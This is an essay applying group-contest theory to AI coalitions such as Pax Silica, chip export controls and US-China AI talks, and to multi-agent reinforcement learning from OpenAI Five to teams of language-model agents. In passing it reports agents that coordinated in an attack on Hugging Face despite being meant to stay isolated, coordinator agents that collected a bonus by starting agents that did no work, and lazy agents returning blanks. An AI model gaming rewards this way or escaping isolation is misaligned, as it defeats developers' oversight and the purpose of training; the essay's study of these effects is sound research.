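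The American government has not relied on its allies to police the use of advanced AI chips. On 16 November, the day after Singapore signed the declaration, the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences for shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the purpose was to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres in those countries, and companies with headquarters in the United States were exempt. American officials evidently thought that Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, might fail to prevent such use, and they put the burden of preventing it on non-American companies.

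Adding members doesn't necessarily weaken the coalition. A lax port is a danger whether or not its government has joined, and membership gives the allies some influence over it. But some weak links remain outside the coalition. The Atlantic Council argues that Australia and India cannot meet the members' need for critical minerals, and that the coalition should pay for refining in other mineral-producing countries to reduce its reliance on China.

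The best-shot rule better fits frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Members can then free ride by leaving the training to an ally and buying access to the result. In Sheremeta's experiment, the strong players made most of the effort under this rule, while the weak ones held back.

However, *Top Guns May Not Fire* (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2013) shows that there can also be "perverse" equilibria in which the members who value the prize most contribute nothing. In the example, on each side, the member with a stake of 30 might contribute 7.5 while the member with a stake of 45 contributes nothing and expects to gain 22.5. If that member took over the work, it would expect to gain only about 15.8. Pax Silica shows no sign of such a reversal. American laboratories train the leading models, and the Atlantic Council reports that members will receive "concierge" services to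 help them buy American AI products.

This kind of free riding works only while the model's owner keeps sharing it. The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic shut out citizens of Pax Silica countries along with all other foreigners. A government that expects more such orders has less to gain from an ally's success and more reason to pay for its own model, even a weaker one.

### National programmes in Europe, Israel and India

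Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave a reason of this kind in December 2026, when she said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. She was speaking in Paris at the launch of the Tech Creators Coalition, an initiative of French president Emmanuel Macron and Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten. Its eight companies are Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. IO+ reported that they want to make Europe less dependent on both the United States and China.

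ASML and Mistral plan to build computing capacity in Europe to train AI models. This is an attempt to pool computing power among middle powers, but by companies rather than states. Leaders from France, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden, Finland and Croatia signed the accompanying pledge, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. The eight companies in the article asked for lighter regulation instead of subsidies. Eighty companies also presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion, and the European Commission is preparing a public fund that could buy stakes in AI and chip companies. Most of this is ordinary investment. ASML, for example, received about 11% of Mistral for its money.

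Macron nevertheless spoke of a race that Europeans could win. If Europe became a third side in the running example, with three members who each had a stake of 30, each side would spend 6.67. Total spending would rise from 15 to 20, and each side's expected gain would fall from 37.5 to 23.3. But the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands also belong to Pax Silica, so Europe is neither clearly a separate side nor wholly part of the American one.

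Israel has relied more on its allies. At the November signing, Erez Askal, who heads the country's National AI Directorate, argued that technological sovereignty comes from "deep alliances", not isolation. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* reports that he offered the coalition Israel's experience in defence and cybersecurity, along with a national institute's methods for putting advanced AI to practical use. Under the best-shot rule, a small member can reasonably leave the frontier to an ally and specialise in something else. India's position is more mixed. It belongs to Pax Silica, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects Indian products to compete with American technology in India as the country pursues its own AI.

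### Export controls as sabotage

So far, effort has meant spending to raise a side's own chance of winning. Contest theorists call costly effort that damages a rival's chance "sabotage", whether or not it is legal. Export controls are an example. When a government blocks the sale of advanced chips to China, Chinese developers get less from each unit of their own spending, while the government pays for enforcement and its companies lose sales. The United States coordinated its October 2022 controls with the Netherlands and Japan, so sabotage can also be a group effort.

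Suppose that, in the running example, one side's controls halve the effect of everything the other side spends. With members' stakes at 30 again, the first side's chance of winning becomes

X / (X + Y/2)

and the conditions for equilibrium are

30 · (Y/2) / (X + Y/2)² = 1 and 30 · (X/2) / (X + Y/2)² = 1

These require X = Y = 6.67. The first side now wins two times out of three, and both sides spend less than the original 7.5. The first side's expected gain rises from 37.5 to 53.3 before the cost of the controls, which the table assumes is 10. If the other side imposes equally effective controls, the chances are even again and each side spends 7.5.

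| Who imposes controls | Ordinary effort per side | Total spending, including controls | First side's expected gain | Second side's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 7.5 | 15 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| First side only | 6.67 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 23.3 |
| Both sides | 7.5 | 35 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

At this price, each side does better by imposing controls whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had imposed them. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November chip rule.

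The research gives some support to each part of this result. In their survey *Sabotage in contests*, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) note that contestants mostly sabotage the ablest rival and that the possibility of sabotage reduces productive effort. But Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, found that it may increase both lobbying effort and rent dissipation. Konrad also calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, because weakening one rival helps all the others too. With only two blocs, nobody else shares the benefit, so each has more reason to use sabotage than it would among many rivals.

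Inside a bloc, however, members share the benefits. In the example, controls that cost 10 are worth 15.8 to the side as a whole but only about 5.3 to each member. A member that had to bear the whole cost would refuse, even though the side would gain. The Netherlands may be in this position. In December Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing of chip-making machines in China, and the Dutch and French governments strongly opposed it. They may also have doubted that the controls would work or resented American pressure, among other reasons.

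Sabotage can also change who contributes on a team. *Sabotage in team contests* (Dogan and colleagues, 2019) starts from a model in which some members contribute nothing. When sabotage is added, the model has a single equilibrium, in which every member contributes. Baik and Lee explain that this sabotage can target a particular member of the other team. If this applied to chip controls, restrictions on a leading Chinese company might push others that had relied on it to spend more themselves. The controls could then reduce free riding on the side they were meant to weaken, if the Chinese laboratories act as a side at all.

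### The US–China dialogue

The two powers have also begun to cooperate on some dangers. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on communication in military crises. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes a case in which the channel could be used. If AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

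Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. In mid-November the channel was still not operating, and officials relied mainly on direct contact between senior figures.

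Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to 24 часа's *Доналд Тръмп*, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump said cooperation should extend to AI. They agreed to draw up an action plan for their countries' overall relations. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely".

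In a pure contest, neither side would warn the other of an accident, because whatever harms one improves the other's chances. Both would benefit from an agreement to spend less, but an incident channel does not limit spending. Its likely purpose is to prevent harm to both countries, and the model leaves out such shared harm. The channel is only modest evidence of this common interest, since agreeing to talk requires little of either side. Intense rivals can also share a hotline, as the United States and the Soviet Union did from 1963.

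### How far states meet the conditions

Pax Silica fits the model better when its members restrict China's access to technology than when they invest in their own technology.

1. Identifiable sides: partly met. The list of signatories is public, but European members are also trying to depend less on the United States, and some members, including the Emirates, work with China as well.

2. Effort is costly and lost: met for export controls and for aid such as the Panama project, if the money is ever spent. The condition is not met for commercial investment, which makes up most of the sums that officials and companies have announced.

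3. Members' efforts combine: met for supply-chain security, where one government's lax enforcement exposes the others. For frontier models it depends on whether the United States continues to give its allies access.

4. One side wins at the other's expense: partly met. It holds for military advantage and for some control over supply chains, provided that both powers want the same prize, but a serious AI accident could harm both.

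5. Members decide for themselves and can free ride: mostly met. The San Francisco Declaration leaves enforcement to each government and sets no penalties. But the United States can restrict the supply of chips to its own allies, which gives it a power over them that no member has in the basic model.

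## Do teams of agents trained against each other fit it?

A developer who trains AI agents in teams chooses each agent's side and what it is rewarded for, so the divided loyalties of laboratories and states do not arise. The method is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together, each adjusting its behaviour to the rewards it receives. Researchers have mostly applied it to games. These games have clear sides and a clear winner, but most leave out the waste of a group contest, because fighting uses up nothing the agents could otherwise have enjoyed.

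### The rewards of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five was a system that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes compete to be the first to destroy a particular building in the other's base. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions two games to none, and it then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained it.

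A separate copy of one neural network controlled each hero. The network represented a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the hero can observe. Training repeated the same steps for months: two teams played, the software calculated a reward for each hero, and an optimiser adjusted the network to make actions more likely if they had been followed by better rewards than expected. In 80% of games the latest network ran both teams. In the rest it played against an older version of itself, which kept it able to beat strategies that the latest version no longer used.

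A game lasts about 45 minutes and takes some 20,000 decisions, so a reward for victory alone shows little about which decisions helped. OpenAI added smaller rewards and penalties for events that human players generally consider good or bad. For example, every hero on the winning team received 5, while a hero that died lost 1. In a small test without the extra rewards, the agents still learned to beat a simple scripted opponent, but they needed much more practice.

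OpenAI then mixed each hero's own raw reward, ρᵢ, with the average for its team, ρ̄:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

The paper calls τ "team spirit". At τ = 0 a hero receives only what it earns itself, and at τ = 1 all five heroes receive the average. Team spirit plays the part of cohesion (α), the weight that a member of a group gives to its fellow members' payoffs, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as its own. The two numbers differ, because the team's average includes the hero's own reward. Once the formula is multiplied out, a hero's own raw reward counts for 1 − 4τ/5 and each teammate's counts for τ/5. Dividing the second by the first gives

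α = τ / (5 − 4τ)

OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. This corresponds to out-group spite (σ), the weight that a member gives to lowering the rival side's payoff, even at a cost to itself. Each enemy's raw reward counts for −1/5, so relative to the hero's own reward

σ = 1 / (5 − 4τ)

| Team spirit (τ) | Cohesion (α) | Out-group spite (σ) | Gain in the chance of winning that would justify a hero's death |
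|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 10 percentage points |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 7.6 percentage points |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 3.6 percentage points |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 percentage points |

The last column applies these weights to a hero that could sacrifice itself for the team. Winning instead of losing is worth 10 to the hero at any level of team spirit, 5 for the victory and 5 for denying it to the enemy. Its own death costs it 1 − 4τ/5, because its teammates share the rest of the penalty. (The calculation ignores the gold and experience that the killer collects, and the adjustments OpenAI made for when in the game a reward arrived.)

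OpenAI Five began training at a team spirit of 0.3 and finished at 1. Rerun, a second system that OpenAI trained from scratch, went from 0.3 to 0.8 and matched the original's skill before the planned rise to 1. The developers wanted the team to win, but they started low because a hero rewarded for its teammates' actions has more trouble learning which of its own actions worked. In their tests, a team spirit of 0 gave the fastest progress at the start, and 0.5 did best once the agents reached medium skill. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best later in training.

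In contest theory, α and σ are preferences that members bring with them. Here the developers set both by hand and raised them during training. For a short period they drew the level of team spirit at random from four values before each game and let the agents observe it, but they decided this was not helping.

OpenAI subtracted the enemy's rewards because only one team can win and whatever helps one team hurts the other, so a positive σ does not imply hostility in this case. The subtraction can still produce behaviour that meets the definition of spite. At τ = 1, a hero does better by giving up one unit of reward from gold whenever this reduces the enemy team's total reward by more than one unit.

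Developers had set preferences in this way before. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two agents to play Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other. The player who missed the ball always lost 1. The agents learned to compete when the scorer gained 1, and to keep the ball in play when the scorer also lost 1.

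### From video games to language models

Two other projects from 2019 trained teams to play hide-and-seek and capture the flag, in which each side tries to steal the other's flag. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) lists both among the successes of training two teams in zero-sum games, where one team's gain is the other's loss. It also cites the hide-and-seek work as a precedent for dividing rewards equally among teammates. Equal division amounts to setting team spirit to 1 from the start, a level OpenAI Five reached only gradually.

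Developers valued these games for the skills that competition produced. Fanti (2023), in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, explains that when one agent improves, its opponents face a harder task and have to improve too, as long as no agent becomes too strong for the others to beat. Unlike resources spent on conflict, which are lost, the skills of both teams stay with the developer whichever team wins.

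Since 2025 researchers have applied competitive training to language models, though often with one agent on each side. *SPIRAL* (2025) has a model play zero-sum games against itself to improve its reasoning. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model both writes tasks as a challenger and answers them as a solver, so there are no teams. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists debate, negotiation and exercises between a "red team" and a "blue team" as uses of self-play, but does not specify whether each team has more than one member. Social deduction games such as Mafia, where a few players secretly work together against the rest, are closer to a group contest, and *SPIRAL* cites a paper on training language models to play them.

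Agents can also act together without a team reward. In July 2026, agents coordinated during an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. This was not a contest between teams.

### Lazy agents

Recent work on language models is more useful for understanding how members of a single team divide effort. Researchers call an agent "lazy" if it stops contributing because the team gets the reward anyway. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes this as free riding.

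Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that one agent became lazy in a team of two that solved mathematics problems. One agent planned and monitored the work, and the other was supposed to do the reasoning. They took turns, and the reward for the final answer counted equally towards every turn. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or copied what the planner wrote.

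To measure the laziness, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one agent's contribution and recorded how much the next step changed. Before training, blocking either agent's contribution changed the next step substantially. After training, blocking the reasoning agent's contributions had much less effect than blocking the planner's, and the team's score on a standard mathematics test fell from 75.0 to 74.4. Instructions to avoid trivial responses raised the score to 75.6 but didn't remove the imbalance.

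Those differences in score are small. The laziness also had a different cause from free riding in the contest model, since neither agent lost anything by making an effort, and both ran on the same network with different instructions. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the training formula, which divides the weight of each turn by the number of turns. If a two-turn exchange and a four-turn exchange earn the same reward, each turn counts for a half in the short exchange and a quarter in the long one, so training favours the short one. Exchanges in which one agent does nothing tend to be short. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it.

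Free riding and laziness may therefore need opposite remedies. In the contest model, greater cohesion corrects free riding, because at α = 1 a member weighs the whole benefit to its side. But a learning agent may hold back because it cannot tell whether its effort made a difference, and sharing every reward makes this harder to tell. OpenAI started with a low team spirit for this reason.

Another remedy is to reward or punish contributions directly. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) treats a team of language models as players in a public goods game and penalises any agent that contributes less than a minimum. But rewards for taking part can backfire. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes coordinating agents that earn a bonus for running several agents at once and collect it by starting agents that do no useful work.

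### Team size and shared rewards

Experiments by Radke and colleagues suggest that sharing rewards among all agents is not always best, even when the agents have no rivals. In one game, Cleanup, six agents live between a river and an orchard. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats, but apples grow only if the river is clean, and cleaning it earns nothing. The researchers compared six independent agents with two teams of three, three teams of two and a single team of six. Teammates shared their rewards equally, and the researchers ran eight trials of each arrangement.

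The independent agents did badly. In a typical trial, one cleaned the river while five stayed in the orchard, and few apples grew. In the single team of six, four agents usually cleaned and two picked apples, which worked much better but used more cleaners than necessary. The smaller teams earned the most, generally with two cleaners and four pickers, but some free riding remained. With three teams of two, one whole team left the cleaning to the other two teams.

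The same researchers also tested 30 agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round an agent could pay a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. If teammates share rewards, theory predicts cooperation only when the chance of meeting a teammate is at least

2c / (b + c)

With five equal teams, this chance was one in five. When the cost was 1 and the benefit was 2, the threshold was two thirds, and agents learned to cooperate with teammates but not with outsiders. When the benefit was 5, the threshold was one third. The incentives still favoured refusing to cooperate, yet the agents learned to cooperate with everyone. The teams did not compete for a prize in either game, so the cooperation among teammates came from shared rewards, not rivalry.

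Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* why a team can be too large. They imagine a world with two places. Visiting the first earns nothing but makes a reward available at the second, so training gives an agent on its own little encouragement to go to the first. But if a teammate is collecting the reward while the agent is at the first place, the agent receives a share, and training makes it more likely to return. This happens more often in a larger team.

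But each agent in a large team also receives a share of rewards that have little to do with its own actions. In the extreme case, every action appears to earn the same amount, so the agent cannot learn which ones are useful. The paper concludes that large teams can therefore perform worse than small ones.

The result agrees with Mancur Olson's prediction that small groups do better. Free riding doesn't explain it here, though, because even an agent that fully shares its team's interests can fail to learn how to serve them.

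### The missing cost of effort

By design, OpenAI Five meets several conditions of fit. Its sides are fixed, the heroes' efforts combine, and one team wins at the other's expense. It only partly meets the condition that members decide for themselves, because the heroes act separately but run on copies of one network. If training led one hero to hold back in some situation, it would lead the others to do the same.

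The main misfit is the cost of effort. A Dota 2 hero's reward falls when it dies or loses health or magical energy, but not when it spends gold, the resource that most resembles conflict spending. The hero earns a reward for gaining gold, keeps that reward after spending the gold, and can earn a little more for the purchase. Gold and time also have no use outside the game. At one stage the agents moved around as a group of five and fought any opponent they met, which lost them resources elsewhere on the map. That loss mattered only because it hurt their prospects later in the same game. *BattleAgentBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists no penalty for shooting in its tank battles between pairs of prompted, untrained language models.

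OpenAI's subtraction of enemy rewards hides the costs that remain. Suppose all ten heroes die in a battle. Each loses 1, but the enemy team's average also falls by 1, so every hero ends up with 0 after the subtraction, as if nobody had fought. In the running example, subtracting the other side's payoff would leave each side with 0, whether both spent 7.5 or both spent 22.5. The teams' rewards always add up to zero, however much the teams waste, so they cannot show any dissipation.

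To measure dissipation, a training environment would need fighting to use up resources that agents could put to another valuable use. Fanti's survival game meets part of this requirement. Agents receive a reward of 1 for every step they stay alive, and teammates share their rewards. In the most competitive version, the killer gains 100 and the victim loses 100, and the victim then receives −1 a step instead of 1. The gain and loss of 100 cancel out, but if the game continues for another 50 steps, the victim's side loses a further 100 that nobody gains. In the least competitive version, kills earn nothing and agents have no significant reason to attack, so comparing how long agents survive in the two versions would give a rough measure of the damage. But an agent that attacks without being hurt gives up nothing, because it receives the reward for staying alive whether it fights or not.

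Trained agents can learn to avoid a game that only hurts them. In the cooperative version of Pong, where both players lost a point whenever either missed, the agents learned to delay serving the ball, while agents in the competitive version learned to serve quickly. But the cooperative players had no prize to win, so this does not show how agents would weigh a prize against what they would lose by fighting for it.

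A better test could use the orchard from Cleanup. Two teams of three agents would compete for a prize of 90, and each agent would have 40 turns. Each turn, an agent would either pick an apple worth 1 or work to raise its team's chance of winning, and Tullock's formula would set that chance. If no agent works to win the prize, the agents collect 240 apples and a coin toss decides the winner, for a total of 330. Any shortfall from that total directly measures dissipation. If each agent maximizes only its own payoff, the agents use 15 turns in all on the contest in equilibrium, and the total falls to 315. If each team acts as one player, they use 45 turns and the total falls to 285.

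Each agent would need its own policy, so that one could learn to hold back while its teammates fought. The researchers would also have to count the apples before any rewards were shared or subtracted. They could then set α and σ to zero and see whether the agents still spent more than the theory predicts, as people do in laboratory contests. If the agents did, loyalty and hostility could not fully explain overspending, and errors in learning would become a more likely explanation.

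## Does rivalry with an outside group make a coalition more cohesive?

People often contribute more to their group when this helps it beat a rival, but there is much less evidence that rivalry makes them more generous to its members in general. Conflict is commonly thought to strengthen people's loyalties, as when a nation pulls together in wartime. If it had the same effect on AI agents, a contest between coalitions would reduce free riding inside each of them, and the basic model would miss this because it keeps members' preferences fixed. People bring their own loyalties to a conflict, whereas OpenAI decided how much its Dota 2 agents would value one another's rewards. Experiments with language-model agents have so far shown more about the effects of instructions and imitation than about those of rivalry.

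### Three claims that often get merged

Rivalry might make the members of a group cooperate more with each other, which would raise cohesion (α). It might also make them more hostile to outsiders, which would raise out-group spite (σ). Either effect could occur without the other, and the combination of the two is called parochial altruism.

Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, write a person's preferences as

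u = x + α · xᵢ + γ · xₒ

where x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ is a fellow member's and xₒ is an outsider's. Someone who would pay to harm outsiders has a negative γ, so σ is the same number with the sign reversed.

Behaviour in a contest rarely reveals whether a member cares about its allies (α) or wants to harm its rivals (σ). In the running example, with each side at its equilibrium effort of 7.5, a member gives up 1 to add one more unit of effort. That unit brings the member 1 and its two allies 2 together, while the three rivals together lose 3. A member with α = 0.5 and no spite values the extra unit at 2. So does a member with σ = 1/3 who cares nothing for its allies, so an observer would see both make the same effort. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* describes the same problem in real conflicts, where joining the fight usually helps one group and harms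 the other, so people may act from "ingroup love", "outgroup hate" or both. Competition can also change what a selfish member earns by contributing, which would change its behaviour even if α and σ stayed at zero.

### Experiments with and without a rival

*Between-group competition and human cooperation* (Puurtinen and Mappes, 2008) shows the importance of payoffs in an experiment with 192 Finnish students, who played in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 units of money and could put some of it into a group project. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the group, so a student got back half of each unit he or she gave. In another version, they also paired the groups, and the group that had earned more took twice the difference in earnings from the other.

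Over ten rounds, students earned an average of 251 units without competition and 333 with it. Since average earnings in a round equal 20 plus the average contribution, students must have contributed about 5 units a round without competition and about 13 with it. Contributions fell over time in groups without rivals but held nearly steady in groups with them. Under competition, students also reported 14 points more anger, on a 100-point scale, at members who contributed less than they did, and 5 points more guilt when they earned more than the rest of their group.

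But the competition had removed the private cost of contributing. A student who gave one unit still lost half of it, but the transfer between groups returned exactly half a unit to each member, so a selfish student lost nothing by giving everything. Even a slight concern for teammates, or a slight wish to beat the other group, would have been enough to make a student contribute, and students may have had either before the game began. The anger and guilt are better evidence that attitudes changed, although the students reported these feelings themselves.

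In *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, Rebers and Koopmans (2012) kept the private cost of contributing the same with and without a rival group. Dutch students in groups of six each received €2 to keep or contribute. A contribution brought €0.60 to every member of the group, including the contributor, who therefore lost €1.40. When there was a rival group, this money came out of a fixed bonus of €43.20 that the two groups divided according to their contributions. A contribution increased one group's share only by reducing the other's, so for the two groups together the contributed money was wasted, like effort in a group contest.

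In a pilot study of 87 students, 70% contributed money when their group had a rival, compared with 38% and 36% in two versions without one. A selfish student would have kept the money in every version, so selfishness can't explain the difference. But the result does not show that rivalry made students care more about their teammates. Only students with a rival could harm another group by contributing, so students who were equally spiteful in every version would produce the same pattern.

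The difference was also smaller in the main experiment, where members could pay to reduce one another's earnings after they had all decided whether to contribute. In the two conditions without a rival, 40% and 43% of members contributed, compared with 53% when there was a rival. This difference was not statistically significant among 122 participants. The prospect of punishment may have weakened the effect of rivalry, or the sample may have been too small to detect it.

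A group may not need an opponent to become more cooperative. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, let participants compare their group's contributions with those of another group whose results had no effect on theirs. The comparison alone raised cooperation, and none of the gains were lost to conflict because the groups were not fighting over anything. Some of the apparent effect of rivalry may therefore come from comparison with another group. An alliance could test this at little expense by publishing how well each member inspects its ports.

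### Punishing free riders

A group can also reduce free riding by punishing it, even if its members don't grow to like each other more. In Rebers and Koopmans' main experiment, students with a rival spent an average of €0.39 on punishing members who had kept their money, compared with €0.17 among students without a rival. Each 10 cents spent on punishment cost its target 30 cents. Students spent very little on punishing contributors, and rivalry did not significantly change that amount.

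The increase in punishment was marginally significant (p = 0.074) once the analysis accounted for students in the same group having seen the same behaviour. Students' expectations of each other had a stronger influence. Those who thought their fellow members would punish free riders spent more on punishment themselves, and this link was stronger when there was a rival. Once Rebers and Koopmans accounted for the stronger link, they found no significant further effect of competition. Rivalry seems to have made students more willing to join in punishment they expected from others, rather than more willing to punish alone.

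Studies of people who lived through war gave similar results. Rebers and Koopmans cite research in 12 societies, two of which showed a relatively high willingness to punish that the researchers attributed to recent warfare. Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, describe an experiment with elderly Israelis before, during and after the 2006 war with Hezbollah. During the war, participants rejected more low offers, at a cost to themselves, and returned more money to people who had trusted them with a lot. The amounts they first offered did not change significantly, so the war seems to have affected how people rewarded and punished each other more than how generous their first offers were.

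### Belfast before, during and after the riots

Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, studied Belfast, where Catholics and Protestants have a long history of violence and mostly attend separate schools. They paid residents £5 for answering a survey and then gave 466 of them a chance to donate the money. Each resident could give to one randomly chosen institution: the local Catholic primary school, the local Protestant one or the charity Save the Children. The researchers also dropped 832 stamped letters, addressed to invented Catholic, Protestant and cancer charities, and counted how many arrived.

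About 76% of residents donated to their own side's school, compared with 52% who donated to the other side's. With other characteristics held at their average, the probability of donating to the other side's school fell from 64% for residents who felt least threatened by the other community to 20% for those who felt most threatened. The return rate for letters addressed to the other side's charity fell from 70% in the least threatened neighbourhoods to 30% in the most threatened.

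Threat had no detectable connection with how much residents helped their own side, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Wealth mattered more, with people in the least deprived neighbourhoods returning 72% of letters, compared with 48% in the most deprived.

The threatened residents may have differed from their neighbours in other ways, so observing the same places as a conflict worsened would be more informative. The researchers were able to do this when the city council restricted the flying of the Union flag in December 2012 and riots broke out. They had tested two of the affected neighbourhoods in May 2012, and they returned in January 2013, during the riots, and again in May and June.

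Donations to residents' own schools fell by £1.23 on average during the riots, whereas they should have risen if conflict increases cohesion. They fell more than donations to the other side's schools or the neutral charity, although the £1.23 drop was significant only at the 10% level. Across all recipients, donations fell by £1.03, and the statistical evidence for this drop was stronger. After the riots, donations to residents' own schools rose by £1.04.

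This is suggestive but not strong evidence against the idea that conflict unifies a group. The researchers had only 49 donations from before the riots, divided among three institutions, and they surveyed different people each time. They also had no comparable city without riots. The season could explain some of the pattern, since people may have less to spare in January, just after Christmas, than in May or June.

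Silva and Mace suggest another reason for the result, which is that greater unity may bring no advantage in a dispute over flags, housing or schools. A donation to a primary school did not help either community win the argument about the flag. In Rebers and Koopmans' experiment, by contrast, every contribution increased the group's share of the bonus. The two results are compatible if rivalry makes people contribute to winning but not to their group's welfare in general. In that case, competition with China might persuade American AI laboratories to guard their models together without making them more willing to share chips.

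Some studies of conflict find greater generosity. Silva and Mace cite one from Burundi in which the people who had suffered most in the fighting between Hutus and Tutsis gave more to anonymous members of their community. But the donors did not know which side the recipient belonged to, so the study does not show whether they had become more loyal to their own side or more generous to everyone.

### Are the loyal also the hostile?

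Researchers used to measure favouritism by comparing how much people gave to insiders and to outsiders from their own money. Böhm and colleagues point out that a completely selfish person gives nothing to either and so appears unbiased. They therefore used two sets of choices. In one, people divided money between themselves and a fellow member. In the other, they divided it between a fellow member and an outsider and could keep none.

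Among 171 German students, grouped by whether they studied engineering or business, those who were more generous with their own money also tended to treat insiders and outsiders more equally. The correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.46 among 193 supporters of two fiercely rival football clubs, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04. Kindness to insiders and bias against outsiders therefore tended to appear in different people.

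Generous people and people biased towards their own group may still both join a fight. The football supporters played in teams of three against three supporters of the other club, and could pay to benefit their teammates while harming their opponents. More generous supporters contributed more, as did those more biased towards their own club. Each trait helped to predict contributions after Böhm and colleagues controlled for the other. However, even together with age and gender, the two traits accounted for only 12% of the variation in contributions.

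The football study shows who contributes to a rivalry, but not how rivalry changes them. Böhm and colleagues consider it well established that people exposed to conflict are more helpful towards their own group. They think it is much less clear whether these people come to care more about insiders or less about outsiders, and describe their own results on this as mixed. Böhm (2016), in *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, had also called the evidence on parochial altruism mixed nearly a decade earlier. Hostility also depends on who the outsiders are and what people can do to them. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* reports that people were less inclined to harm another group when they also had the chance to help it.

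### Why rivalry might need repeated dealings

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, offer a theory of when conflict between groups produces cooperation within them. They simulated populations of 40 groups with 24 members each. Members met in pairs, and each could give some of their endowment to the other, who received double the amount. Each member's strategy determined how much they gave at first and how they responded to what their partner gave. "Escalating" members returned a little more than they had received, so two of them would end up giving everything. "De-escalating" members returned a little less, so two of them would end up giving nothing.

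When members of a group met repeatedly but groups did not compete, cooperation appeared and then collapsed. The population drifted until it became vulnerable to members who answered small transfers with larger ones and large transfers with smaller ones. Members who de-escalated then replaced them. Competition between groups, in which a winning group could replace a losing one, also usually failed to support cooperation if members met only once. It succeeded only when few members moved between groups, the outcome of the competition depended very closely on each group's resources, and members moved before the gains from cooperation were made.

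Together, repeated meetings and group competition sustained cooperation in a much wider range of conditions than either did alone. Cooperation often far exceeded the sum of what each produced separately, so Efferson and colleagues call it super-additive. In these cases, members evolved to escalate cooperation with insiders and de-escalate it with outsiders.

The researchers found this pattern among the Ngenika and the Perepka, two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. Each participant received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for a labourer. The first player could pass some of it to the second, who decided in advance how much to return for each possible transfer. The odds of a larger first transfer were about six times as high when both players belonged to the same group. Second players also returned more to members of their own group, escalating with them and de-escalating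 with outsiders.

This experiment tested the effect of a partner's group, not of rivalry. The two groups lived about 30 kilometres apart, nobody remembered any hostilities between them, and they did not compete for anything in the game. The theory also concerns evolution, in which cooperation spreads because cooperative groups replace others over many generations. Its simulated individuals do not become more loyal when a rival appears. A contest of a few years between the United States and China is too short for this process, but a developer who repeatedly trained teams of agents, copied the winners and discarded the losers would be using a similar one.

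### Language-model agents

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) looked for the same effect without any training. Six agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In each tournament, all six agents ran on the same small model, which was Qwen3, Phi4 or Cogito. The prompts called the two moves "action a" and "action b" so that words such as "cooperate" would not influence the agents. Each match could last several rounds, and either agent could end it early.

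The researchers compared three kinds of tournament, running each five times per model. In the repeated-play version, every agent played all five others and aimed for the highest personal score. In the group-competition version, the agents formed two teams of three, played only members of the other team, and aimed for the highest group score. The combined version also had teams, but each agent played both teammates and rivals, and its prompt gave it both goals.

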